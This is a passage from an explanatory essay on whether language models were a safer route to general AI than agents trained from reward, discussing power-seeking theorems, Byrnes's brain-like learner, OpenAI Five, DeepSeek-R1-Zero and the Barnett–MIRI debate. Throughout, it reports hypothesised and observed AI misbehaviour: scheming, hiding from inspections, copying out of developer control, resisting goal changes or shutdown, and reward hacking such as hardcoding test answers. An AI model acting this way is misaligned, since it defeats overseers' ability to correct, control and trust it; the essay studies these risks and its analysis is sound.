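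Suppose an agent can end up in any of four final states, one of which is being switched off, and then stays there forever. If it maximises its average reward over unlimited time, the rewards along the way don't count, so it should head for the final state with the highest reward. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. Being switched off gets the highest reward in 6 of these, and in the other 18 the best policy avoids being switched off. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) proves the same three-quarters bound for a similar example and notes that with enough alternatives, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

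The theorem is sound, but its assumptions are strong. It describes agents that act optimally. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), treats these as a reasonable stand-in for highly intelligent agents, and also extends the theory to policies that agents actually learn. The theorem counts every arrangement of the rewards equally, whereas developers choose one on purpose. Keeping options open in a small world is also very different from overpowering humanity. By 2024 Turner regretted the thousands of hours he had spent proving such theorems, because he no longer believed that training produces agents that seek to maximise reward.

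Thorstad also points out that something can be useful for almost any goal without an agent being willing to do anything to get it. Money would help him achieve many of his aims, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The argument for catastrophe requires agents that will disempower everyone alive to get what they want, and he finds that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish that agents will go that far.

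Thorstad's objection works much better for language models than for the agents people once expected. His scruples come from human nature and a human upbringing, and a language model picks up at least the habit of acting as if it had some. An agent trained from scratch would have only the scruples it had learned from its reward. Both have the same incentive to gain power, but the agent would have less to counteract it. Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero, which does not resist being switched off, provide no direct evidence because they had no conception of the world outside the game.

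### Three days of self-play

Eliezer Yudkowsky had long argued that AI could "foom", his term for going from modest to overwhelming ability very quickly. Robin Hanson, the economist who expected brain emulations, had debated this with him for years. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (October 2017), Yudkowsky argued that DeepMind's new program was evidence for his side.

Yudkowsky wrote that AlphaGo Zero had discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go, which was supposed to be hard to replace, and had played better without it. A single laboratory had done this with one fairly simple network, whereas Hanson's view would suggest drawing on a wide market of specialised components. The program became superhuman after three days of self-play, and Go programs went from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human in about two years. None of this required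 an AI to improve its own design, which was the main mechanism in Yudkowsky's original argument. He added that he would have lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's progress.

Yudkowsky conceded that Go is a closed system that suits self-play, and that AlphaGo was clearly not a general AI. He also mentioned that the program used only four of Google's specialised chips. It did when playing, but training it took far more computing power.

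Hanson replied that the dispute was about whether one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across tasks as varied as those in the whole economy. Programmers already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and he saw AlphaGo Zero as one more. Most real problems need complicated combinations of such tools, so finding another is little evidence about whether some final tool will ever let a system handle them all.

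Language models have since given both Yudkowsky and Hanson some evidence for their views. One simple method turned out to cover an enormous range of tasks, which fits badly with Hanson's emphasis on complexity. But the method works by absorbing what people have written, which fits his emphasis on accumulated human knowledge. An agent that learns by self-play has no particular reason to slow down at human level, and AlphaGo Zero passed it without a pause. A system that learns from human text has at least some reason to slow down there, because there is little text by anyone more capable. A general agent that could practise in a good simulation of the world would therefore have made sudden gains more likely, if anyone could have built the simulation.

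### Steven Byrnes and the brain-like learner

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, makes the most detailed case that a different kind of AGI would be worse than language models. Shapira, in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, gives Byrnes's probability of doom as 90%. Byrnes expects language models to stop improving before they become truly dangerous, and he expects a learner built on the brain's principles to overtake them.

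In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes classes this hypothetical system as a form of reinforcement learning, closer to MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learned the rules of its games for itself, than to any language model. Put simply, it would work like this:

1. A model of the world, learned from experience, predicts what would happen if the system carried out a plan.
2. A second learned part, the critic, gives each predicted situation s a value, V(s).
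3. The system carries out the plan that the critic values most.
4. A reward function, which programmers write and the system doesn't learn, scores the result. Training then corrects V(s) in proportion to r + γV(s′) − V(s), much as it corrected the Atari agent's estimates.

The system keeps learning for as long as it runs. In people, the reward function corresponds to innate drives such as hunger and pain, which Byrnes locates mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem.

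Bostrom's worry about perverse instantiation applies again in this design, because the reward function is code that shapes what the system wants regardless of what the programmers meant. Goal misgeneralisation also applies, in a narrower form. If a brain-like learner ran past the coin, the missing reward would soon correct its critic. But the critic evaluates a plan before the reward function has scored the outcome, and for some plans a later correction comes too late. Byrnes's examples include an AI that copies itself out of its developers' control or edits its own reward function. Continual learning also means that a system's good intentions may change after a year of new ideas.

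His main argument, in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; ASI is artificial superintelligence), starts from the claim that only two things can in practice explain an AI's impressive abilities. The AI may imitate people who do impressive things, or it may have desires about the future and search for actions that fulfil them, which he calls consequentialism. AIs that imitate people are mostly not ruthless, because people mostly aren't. A system that searches for whatever works is ruthless unless something in its desires rules that out. If it wants people to be happy, it will consider drugging them, and if it has a rule against lying, it will treat that as a rule against being caught.

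Byrnes thinks language models get nearly all their capability from imitation, in pretraining. *Foom & Doom 2* illustrates this with a model's chance of producing a hard mathematical proof. A random network might have a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance, rising to perhaps 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after RLHF and 30% after RL on checkable tasks. On a logarithmic scale, pretraining accounts for about 95% of that improvement, slightly less than the 99% he states. He made up the figures to illustrate his view, so they aren't evidence for it.

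A brain-like learner would have no such help. Byrnes gives the example of watching someone queue for ice cream. Most people would feel some pull to join in, or sympathy if the person looked sad. Someone with no social instincts would learn only that queuing is a way to get ice cream. Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to see all human behaviour this way, however well it understood people. Humans don't because they evolved social drives, which he guesses would take a few dozen to a few hundred lines of code. Nobody knows what that code is, and he is trying to find it in his own research.

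He also explains why developers can't simply use RLHF. The reward model in RLHF makes small adjustments to a system that already behaves in a human way. A brain-like learner would build its whole behaviour from the reward, and a reward based on what people observe is the same whether the learner behaves well or misbehaves without being caught.

Byrnes is nevertheless less pessimistic than Yudkowsky. He thinks programmers could write an AI's drives themselves, whereas evolution shaped human desires indirectly, through drives that shaped people over a lifetime. He also thinks a powerful AI could care about how it acts as well as about results, just as a person can sincerely want to be a good friend.

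### Replies to Byrnes

The obvious reply is that people pursue goals well enough to build civilisations, yet few of them are ruthless sociopaths. Byrnes agrees, and takes this as a sign that a solution probably exists. One commenter on the 2026 post is more hopeful, arguing that people evolved to be good company because others avoided those who weren't, and that developers could put AI under the same pressure. The commenter adds that deceiving everyone for years is hard work, and that developers can inspect an AI's network and run as many tests as they like. Byrnes answers that keeping two stories straight is easy, since people do it whenever they discuss a television show's plot and then its actors. He argues that lying tires people because it upsets them, so an AI without that reaction could work out what its overseers were looking for, and that training it on the results of inspections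 would teach it to hide.

Other commenters accept his account of the brain but doubt that language models must end up the same way. He asks them to imagine millions of models sealed in a simulation for thousands of years. To invent new sciences, as humanity has since the Stone Age, the models would have to keep updating themselves, using some test to decide which ideas to keep. That test would act as a goal and gradually outweigh what they had learned from people. One commenter replies that developers could keep training the model's character throughout, so character training need not shrink to nothing as a share of the total. He gives this a better than 50% chance of working, though he is less sure about superintelligence.

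A blunter reader complains that Byrnes is worrying about a machine that people concerned with AI risk made up. This objection has some force against a forecast, but the claim that we got lucky requires a comparison with a machine that nobody built. Byrnes says he would "DEFINITELY feel confused" if a company dropped pretraining, trained a system by reinforcement learning from a random start, and got one that wasn't ruthless. No one has run this test on a general system.

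His argument is strongest where the reward alone shapes the system's desires and nobody has worked out how to put kindness into it. It depends on programmers failing to find the right drives, which he thinks likely but doesn't prove. It is also less reassuring about language models than it first appears, because he considers them fairly safe only due to limits he thinks they have, and he expects companies to keep working until they overcome those limits.

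### Dangers that don't depend on the kind of AI

Some dangers have little to do with how an AI learns. Turner, who rejects many of the classic arguments, still worries about governments misusing AI, competitive pressure to hand decisions to machines, and wealth and power concentrating among AI's owners. An obedient AI is useful to a dictator however it was trained. Language models do make some misuse possible earlier, because they can explain chemistry to anyone who asks, but an equally capable general agent would have had to learn the same chemistry.

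The table compares a general agent trained from scratch on reward, including a brain-like learner, with a language model of similar ability.

| Worry | Without human text | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Perverse instantiation | Sharper | Developers must put the whole goal into the reward |
| Reward hacking | Sharper | The reward is just as faulty, and no human habits compete with the hack |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Somewhat sharper | The agent has fewer human concepts, though continual learning can correct some errors |
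| Power-seeking | Sharper | The incentive is the same, with fewer scruples against it |
| Hidden inner goals | Probably sharper | The agent becomes good at pursuing goals before it understands people |
| Sudden gains | Sharper if good simulations exist | Self-play doesn't depend on human examples |
| Deception early in development | Weaker | The agent knows little about people or its own training |
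| Copying human vices | Weaker | It has no human writing to copy them from |
| Misuse | Unchanged | The danger comes from the user's aims |
| Concentration of power | Unchanged | It depends on who controls the system |

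## Could such an agent have reached general intelligence first?

All these comparisons are with an agent that nobody built. If nobody could have built it before language models arrived, people did not avoid it by luck. The agents of the 2010s mastered one game after another, but their training relied on a fast, exact simulator and a clear score, which most real-world tasks lack.

### What self-play needs

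Go has rules that settle who has won. An agent can also practice it easily, because a company can run thousands of games at once on its computers, which it couldn't do with a hospital.

OpenAI Five played about 45,000 years of Dota 2 against itself over ten months before it beat the game's champions (OpenAI, 2019). Robots can't practise faster than real time, so getting that much experience in ten months would take about 54,000 robots working day and night.

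Even then, the agent had a lot of help. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) explain in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that it received about 16,000 numbers describing the game instead of images of the screen, because drawing every frame would have multiplied the computing power required. Handwritten rules set the order in which its characters bought equipment. The reward counted deaths and resources as well as victories, and these extra signals were important for training to succeed.

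All this practice taught the agent to play 17 of the game's 117 characters. OpenAI spent several weeks training it with up to 25. It reached roughly the 95th percentile of players with the new characters, but it wasn't learning fast enough to reach professional level before the match. Engineers also had to modify the network more than twenty times in ten months to keep up with changes to the game and to their own code.

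The agent did learn some things its makers had not expected. It could cooperate with human teammates, although it had trained only with copies of itself. It also learned to plan further ahead than many people thought reinforcement learning could. An agent that acts every 0.133 seconds and discounts future rewards by a factor of γ per action has a planning horizon of roughly 0.133 / (1 − γ) seconds. Berner and colleagues found that a skilled agent kept improving, with diminishing gains, as they lengthened this horizon from three minutes to between six and twelve.

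They suggested that the same methods could solve any two-team contest that computers can simulate in hundreds of thousands of parallel copies. That claim is ambitious for games, but it doesn't cover most of what people do for a living.

OpenAI acknowledged that gathering so much experience could be impractical outside a simulation, but suggested that the problem might be less serious than it sounds, because it had trained a robotic hand entirely in simulation and the real hand could then turn a block. But engineers know the physics of hands and blocks well enough to simulate them. They have no comparable equations for how a customer will respond to an apology. The best simulators of human responses are now language models, which depend on the human writing that the agent was supposed to do without.

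Training on human text avoids much of this difficulty because the text records what people have already learned from experience, including experience that took years to gain. If text was the only practical route to general skill, then language models did not come first by luck.

### DeepMind's AdA

DeepMind also trained agents to handle more than a single game. In January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT appeared, *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) described an agent called AdA. It learned from reward, without any human text or demonstrations, and could handle tasks it had not encountered in training.

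AdA lives in a simulated three-dimensional world of coloured shapes, with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. Each task has a goal that a program can check, and many have rules about what happens when objects meet. For example, bringing a yellow sphere close to a black cube might replace both with a purple cube. The game can hide these rules, so the agent has to discover them by experiment. It gets several tries at each task and remembers the earlier ones, but its network does not change between tries. During training, a program picked tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent at that stage. On new tasks that researchers had written by hand, AdA improved about as quickly as trained human players.

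This is a good answer to the complaint that a reinforcement-learning agent has to start from scratch on every task. But 10⁴⁰ is the number of ways to combine shapes, places and rules, which is a poor measure of how varied the tasks are. Each try lasted between 10 and 40 seconds, and the team still needed a simulator and an exact score. AdA learned how to experiment in its own world, but it could not have learned there what a lease is or why people take medicine. GPT-3, released more than two years earlier, could explain both to some extent.

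### Is reward enough?

In their 2021 paper *Reward is enough*, David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued that maximising reward could produce all the abilities that make up intelligence. An agent pursuing even a simple goal in a complicated world may need many different skills. On this view, researchers could get a general agent by training a powerful enough learner in a rich enough world.

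TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) criticizes the four researchers for repeating this thesis instead of offering specific evidence for it. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022) argues that a single-number reward is not a sufficient basis for general intelligence. Even if the thesis is right, it does not specify how long the learning would take. This matters because the claim that we got lucky depends on which kind of system could have come first.

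In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that useful human data is running out in mathematics, coding and science, and that future agents will learn mainly from their own long streams of experience. They answer the objection about missing scores by pointing to the many measurements available in the world, such as heart rates, exam results, profits and carbon dioxide levels. They propose that a neural network could combine the measurements that fit a user's goal into a reward, then revise the combination if the user was dissatisfied.

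The best example in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning. It was the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But AlphaProof worked with a program that could check its proofs quickly. Plenty of scores exist outside games, but most arrive too slowly for an agent that needs millions of attempts. A student's exam results, for example, arrive months after the lesson.

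Silver and Sutton also concede that the agents of the game-playing years never moved from closed, simulated problems to the open-ended real world. They think newer agents can, partly because some can now operate computers and reason about open-ended problems, but much of that progress came from systems that began with human data.

### The brain as evidence

The human brain is stronger evidence that learning from experience can lead to general intelligence. OpenAI Five needed more than 2,000 times as much experience to learn one game as a person has had by age 20. A far more efficient way of learning must therefore exist, and researchers such as Steven Byrnes expect someone to find it.

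The human brain shows that an agent can reach general intelligence by learning from experience, but a baby starts with a brain that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years. Much of a person's later experience also consists of other people explaining things, and a child who grew up alone would not reinvent algebra. Silver and Sutton remark in a footnote that experience and human data aren't exact opposites, since a dog learns entirely from experience but people are part of that experience. The brain's example therefore doesn't show that anyone was close to building such an agent in 2018.

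Silver is now trying to build an artificial learner without human data. In January, *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (Kahn, 2026) reported that he had left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence. The new company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5.1 billion, according to the website Aesop Academy (2026). *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Huang and Lin, two of its investors, describes an agent that learns without pretraining or imitation "in a world built to teach it", which someone still has to build. The chip company NVIDIA is working with Ineffable on the computing infrastructure.

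The investment shows confidence in Silver, but only a trained system could show that the method works. Even if one did, the boom in language models would have helped to fund it and supply its chips.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The nearest thing to a test of learning without human examples came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a base model with reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and logic problems, without first showing it any worked solutions. This model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students. It also began to check its own work and try other approaches without being taught to.

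For each problem, the model writes 16 answers. If answer i earns reward rᵢ, training makes that answer more or less probable according to

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (their standard deviation).

An answer that does better than the others becomes more likely, and one that does worse becomes less likely. If all 16 are wrong, they all earn the same reward. None is better than average, so the model learns nothing from the problem. (DeepSeek also rewarded answers for following the required format, which this leaves out.)

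DeepSeek's model averaged 15.6% on the AIME before reinforcement learning. On a problem it solves at that rate, the chance that at least one of 16 answers is correct is 1 − 0.844¹⁶, or about 93%, so it has something to learn from straight away. A network with random settings would write nonsense, and would almost certainly not have produced one correct solution in the roughly 5.3 million answers of DeepSeek's whole training run.

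Guo and colleagues give pretraining much of the credit. The base model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, including a lot of mathematics and code, and they say this let it produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select and improve. Some web pages in the training data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. The experiment shows that a model trained on human text can learn to reason better without copying worked solutions, but not that a network could learn to reason without the text.

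Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek also found it hard to build a dependable reward for tasks such as writing, so for these they used examples from people and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps.

### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether this kind of training teaches a model to solve new problems or makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt has a 1 − (1 − p)^k chance of solving it within k attempts.

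Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a test. It scores 2% with one attempt per problem, but about 92% with 128 attempts. Now suppose training produces a model that always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the others. The trained model scores 60% regardless of the number of attempts, so it does far better than the base model with one attempt but much worse with 128.

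Yue and colleagues found a less extreme version of this pattern in mathematics, coding and problems that involve images. The trained models did better when each model had one attempt at a problem, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was ahead by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. To check for lucky guesses, the researchers read the base model's reasoning on hard problems. In one set of 25 that it had solved, it had produced at least one valid solution to 24. They also found that the base models were already likely to write the reasoning that the trained models used.

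This suggests that reinforcement learning, as developers practised it then, drew mostly on abilities acquired in pretraining. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's answers did add new abilities. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to the reinforcement learning methods of the time and suggest that longer training or more interaction with an environment might do better.

Creating an ability is also hard to distinguish from bringing one out. AlphaZero's untrained network gave some probability to every legal move, so in principle it could have played a champion's game by chance, but nobody would say that it already knew how to play. Yue and colleagues recognise that random text would eventually include any solution, which is why they emphasise that their base models succeeded within a practical number of attempts. But AlphaZero shows that reinforcement learning can create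 skill from almost nothing, at least where an agent can easily practise many times and the score is exact.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, a 2026 reply, argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what its base model can do if it follows a curriculum. A curriculum starts with problems the model can sometimes solve and uses them to prepare it for harder ones, as AdA's training did. This could make groups of 16 wrong answers less common, because success on easier problems may make success on the next ones more likely. But these models had also begun with pretraining. Even if the reply is right about them, a network that starts from nothing would need problems easy enough to solve by accident, and a curriculum leading from those to everything else.

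### If the agents had taken longer

An agent could have come first only if it had arrived very quickly or if training on text had worked much worse than it did. By 2018, researchers had the text, the transformer and enough chips to start building large language models. If agents had needed another thirty years, somebody would very probably have tried training on text in the meantime.

OpenAI Five and AdA give little reason to think that a sudden breakthrough in reinforcement learning was close around 2020. If one had been, we were lucky to avoid it, since people would have faced the more dangerous system with little time to prepare. If training on text had failed instead, AGI might have arrived decades later. Safety researchers would have had more time but much less to study. They now experiment on systems that can discuss morality and write working software, but they might have spent years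 studying agents that move coloured cubes. That work would still have been of some use, since RLHF began with simple agents like these.

Some invented numbers illustrate how the delay changes the comparison. Suppose that AGI built from a language model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, while an agent trained from scratch has a 40% chance with the same preparation. If each extra decade of research halves the agent's remaining risk, the two are equally dangerous after a delay of 20 years, and the agent is safer after 30. If each decade removes only a tenth of the remaining risk, the agent takes about 130 years to become as safe as the language model.

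A delay would also bring risks. Nuclear weapons and pandemics would remain a threat while people waited. Chips would probably be cheaper and more plentiful by the time someone found the right algorithm, so the first general agent might improve more suddenly than it would have in 2020. People who think alignment research needs capable systems to experiment on will expect it to progress slowly without them. Language models will therefore seem luckier to them than to people who think alignment research mostly needs time.

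## Was it luck, or was the theory of the danger mistaken?

People who feel lucky about language models assume that the agents once expected in their place would have been dangerous. Nobody built those agents, so the assumption rests on theory, and language models have so far been easier to steer than many believers in that theory feared. There are three common explanations:

- Luck. The old arguments were right about reinforcement-learning agents, and language models are an exception.
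- Mistaken theory. The arguments were unsound for neural networks of any kind, so an agent trained on reward would probably have been manageable too.
- Untested theory. The arguments are about systems far more capable than today's, whose good behaviour therefore tells us little.

Humanity escaped a real danger only if the luck explanation is right. If the theory of the danger was mistaken, there was little to escape, and if the theory has not yet been tested, the danger may still be ahead.

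### Language models as an exception

Steven Byrnes holds a strong version of the luck view. He expects any system that learns its desires from reward alone to be ruthless, and thinks language models avoid this by imitating people. A reply to Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), a LessWrong post about MIRI researchers' past predictions, gives another reason to see language models as an exception. People at MIRI once imagined an AGI made of parts that were good at abstract reasoning but had no connection to human values. It would work out what people value only once it was running, too late for its designers to use that knowledge to set its goals. A language model already has concepts of what people value while its developers are still training it.

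Nate Soares, who runs MIRI with Yudkowsky, concedes part of this. Barnett quotes him as agreeing that one possible reason for pessimism, that humanity would be completely foreign to an AI, "won't apply in the case of LLMs". Another reply from MIRI's side calls the arrival of AI through deep learning a huge piece of bad news, because neural networks are so opaque, but the central role of language models only a small piece of good news, because sentences might play a part in the system's thinking. This is consistent with the luck claim, because a descendant of AlphaZero would have been just as opaque and would not have thought in sentences.

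### Does training on reward produce an agent that wants reward?

Alexander Turner thinks that much of the old theory misunderstood reinforcement learning. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he considers methods that adjust a policy directly. In the simplest of these, when action a in situation s earns reward r, training changes the network's adjustable numbers, θ, by

Δθ = α r ∇ log π(a|s).

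The last part, ∇ log π(a|s), is the direction of change that makes a more probable in s, and α is a small constant. The reward only sets how far to move in that direction. (Practical methods usually replace r with how much better the result was than expected.) The formula doesn't require the network to have any information about r, or to have r as a goal.

Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever the network was doing at the time, such as recognising rubbish and gripping it. If the robot later discovers what the button does, it could seize the button and press it all day, but training has never strengthened any thought about buttons. And if the robot has come to care about clearing up rubbish, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would turn the robot into one that no longer clears up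 rubbish.

Training does select for agents that get high reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in the training environment, agents that seek red objects do as well as agents that seek reward. Certain algorithms provably end up with the policy that earns the most reward if the learner keeps trying every option. But a person can decline to try cocaine, however rewarding it would be, and a sensible agent could likewise avoid experiments that would change what it wants.

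This is a good argument against Bostrom's fear that agents would take over their own reward signals, but a much weaker one against the other classic worries. An agent that seeks red objects when its designers wanted something else has learned the wrong goal, as the CoinRun agent did. Turner also relies on instrumental convergence, since he expects agents with most goals to avoid the button to keep those goals. Such agents might also resist their developers' attempts to change their goals.

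In a note added in 2023, Turner limited the essay to methods that learn without a model of the world to plan with. AlphaZero does plan with such a model, and Byrnes's brain-like learner would too. Turner thinks the main lessons carry over, though he accepts that the choice of method will affect what an agent comes to value. But AlphaZero's search can look ahead to the end of the game, and the longer it searches, the closer its choices come to whatever wins. The essay's argument is therefore weakest for agents that plan, which are the ones the luck claim is mostly about.

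Turner returned to the subject in *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*. By then, language models were notorious for tricks such as writing the expected test answers into a program instead of solving the problem. He argues that this is different from wanting reward, because the model is finding an unintended way to do the task. He also cites an experiment in which Anthropic gradually nudged Claude towards changing its own reward function, which Claude did in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

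Some readers doubted that the distinction matters much. One saw little practical difference between a model that wants the reward itself and a model that does whatever would earn it, except when the model can overwrite the reward number. Another thought that OpenAI's o3 model did want to "solve the task", but in a sense closer to what training rewards than to what people intend. He expected reinforcement learning to become unsafe if this tendency grew, for reasons much like the old ones.

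Turner retracts one of his 2022 arguments. He had assumed that an agent would acquire its main goals before it learned what reward was, so seeking reward was very unlikely to become one of them. But language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. In this respect, pretraining on human text increases the danger, which counts against both the luck view and Turner's earlier optimism.

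### Counting possible schemers

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue more broadly that the danger was never as great as people thought. In their late 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, they point out that developers can read and change every number in a neural network, and can train it directly towards the behaviour they want. Nobody has that much control over a person or an animal. In the replies to Barnett, a reader who repeats this point gets the standard answer that access to a network's numbers doesn't mean anyone understands them.

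More specifically, they dispute the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument for expecting AI to scheme, which is another name for deceptive alignment. He reasoned roughly as follows. An honest system needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, since any of them gives it a reason to perform well in training. So more possible schemers than honest systems do well in training, and other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

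Belrose and Pope, whom Turner quotes at length in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn anything general. Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from a limited set of examples. If each number can be anything from 0 to 9,999, there are 19,999 possible sums. A function that fits every training example can still give any of these answers to each problem it hasn't seen. If one such function is chosen at random, its chance of getting even ten new problems right is about 1 in 10⁴³. Almost every function that fits the examples is useless on new problems, yet trained networks do learn to add.

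The counting argument fails because training does not choose functions at random. Evan Hubinger, who has used counting arguments himself, agreed that counting functions is invalid. He said he had meant something else, such as counting the parameter settings that produce each kind of behaviour. Turner replied that nobody understands those settings well enough to count them.

Turner and his two allies have the stronger argument here, but its conclusion is limited. It removes a reason to expect scheming without giving one to expect honesty, as Turner himself says. Researchers can also test a network's addition on problems it hasn't seen, whereas a schemer would by definition pass their tests. And Turner's criticism doesn't cover systems that developers deliberately train to act as agents, which the luck claim compares with language models.

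Not everyone who believed in the danger ruled out an easy outcome. In *Alignment By Default* (August 2020), John Wentworth gave about a 10% chance that deep learning, continued along its existing path, would produce aligned AI without any special effort. He thought this more likely to work than many of the elaborate proposals alignment researchers were then discussing.

### Did GPT-4 refute an old prediction?

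Barnett's own argument is about one part of the theory. He says MIRI's researchers used to present two problems as hard. One was to specify what people value, as a function that a computer could use to rate any outcome. The other was to make an AI pursue the outcomes the function rates highly. GPT-4's answers about which outcomes are good are about as reliable as an ordinary person's, and it usually follows instructions as people intend them. Barnett concludes that specifying values turned out to be easier than MIRI expected, and that its researchers should be somewhat more hopeful about alignment.

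Yudkowsky and others replied that the worry had always been about whether an AI would care about human values. Yudkowsky wrote that since 1996 he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. Barnett answered that he had never said otherwise, and his post did open with a warning against this misreading. He argued that people can now ask GPT-4 for its judgement and get a usable answer, whereas an AI that merely understood human values might not give one.

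The old texts support Barnett on what MIRI worried about. In Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, someone who wants to save their mother from a burning building asks a wish-granting device only to move her farther from the building's centre. The device could do this by throwing her out of the building. Yudkowsky adds that a complete description of how a person would judge such outcomes would be finite but not small. In a 2016 paper on value learning, Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a person would be "no easy task". A year later he gave a talk about the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which floods the room because Mickey Mouse tells it only to fill a cauldron. Soares called this fairly realistic for fictional AI. He said the critical work was both designing a good process for learning values and connecting the AI's choices to the result.

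But the same literature contains the reply. The 2017 version of MIRI's technical agenda states that a system smart enough to work out the intended goals is not sufficient, because someone must also build it to pursue them. It compares such a system to people, who know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and use contraception anyway. MIRI's researchers were therefore distinguishing between knowing and caring before GPT-4 seemed to count against their view.

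Yudkowsky also explained that he had stressed the complexity of wishes because it makes an AI's preferences harder to shape, not because an AI would fail to understand them. Shaping them is difficult even when the target is one simple fact, he argued, and it is harder and more dangerous when the target is complicated. One reader suggested that GPT-4 removes this extra difficulty, since a designer could now give an AI a very short goal, such as doing whatever GPT-4 calls good. Barnett accepted this as a fair summary of his view. A critic answered that a designer could just as easily tell an AI to dial a random phone number and ask whoever picks up what is good, and nobody thinks that would solve alignment.

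The comparison with a phone call is not entirely fair. Defenders of Barnett pointed out that a stranger on the phone would be slower than the AI and lack the context for its decisions, whereas a language model can be part of the system and share its knowledge. But the comparison still shows that the short goal helps only if the AI pursues what GPT-4's judgments are meant to capture, instead of looking for strange outcomes that GPT-4 would wrongly rate as good. A strong optimiser might well find such outcomes.

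Barnett makes a good case that language models solved much of a problem MIRI had described as hard, and did so earlier than MIRI expected. He quotes one of Yudkowsky's colleagues admitting that neither of them had predicted such good language skills so soon. His argument doesn't refute the theory that an AI could know what people value and not care. But it supports the luck view more than the mistaken-theory view, because nobody could have used AlphaZero to judge whether an outcome was good.

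Barnett goes further in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a collection of brief posts. He thinks GPT-4 could conceivably predict human morality without caring about it, but he finds it more plausible that its training simply generalised, as a person's upbringing might. He also says GPT-4's good behaviour doesn't immediately imply that AI smarter than people will be easy to align.

### Arguments about stronger systems

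Thane Ruthenis, an alignment researcher, thinks the optimists are right about language models and the pessimists are right about AGI. In *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023), he traces the old fears to facts about people. People can plan in secret, cleverer people are better at it, and people with only slightly different values have often tried to exterminate one another. Optimists say language models have nothing like a tiny person inside them making plans, and he agrees. He takes this as evidence that language models are not AGI, whereas the optimists take it as evidence that AGI will be safe.

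Ruthenis predicted that developers could make language models 1,000 times larger without the models becoming agents or ending the world, so long as the training method stayed the same. He thought such models would also never invent whole new fields of science, because they lacked the same abilities that would make them dangerous. He imagined an optimist who correctly concludes that current systems are safe, keeps improving them, and eventually makes a small design change that removes both the limit on what the AI can do and the reason it was safe. The optimist still thinks of the new system as a language model with a minor adjustment.

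One commenter replied that an AI no smarter than people could still transform research if it were cheap and worked 100 times as fast. The commenter also gave about a 15% chance that language models would be able to automate research while still needing to write their plans down, which would let people watch for dangerous plans by reading the text. Ruthenis conceded that his title was overstated but stood by most of the argument.

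His forecast about size never got a fair test, because the training method changed. Developers added more and more reinforcement learning, and language models became agents. This is roughly the change he warned about, except that developers made it knowingly, in the open, and over several years.

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares defend a more general version of the untested-theory view, one that doesn't depend on language models hitting a limit. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* describes this kind of worry, in which training gives an AI a tangle of strange drives that happen to produce highly rewarded behaviour. The same drives could lead to catastrophe when the AI is more powerful or meets situations unlike its training. If so, we should expect a chatbot to behave well whether or not its drives are safe.

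This makes the view hard to refute with the systems available, which is a weakness but doesn't prove it wrong. Similarly, a bridge that has held up light traffic may still fail under a heavier load. But someone who says that no evidence from weaker systems could count against the theory shouldn't cite bad behaviour by those systems in its favour.

### Can developers learn from failure?

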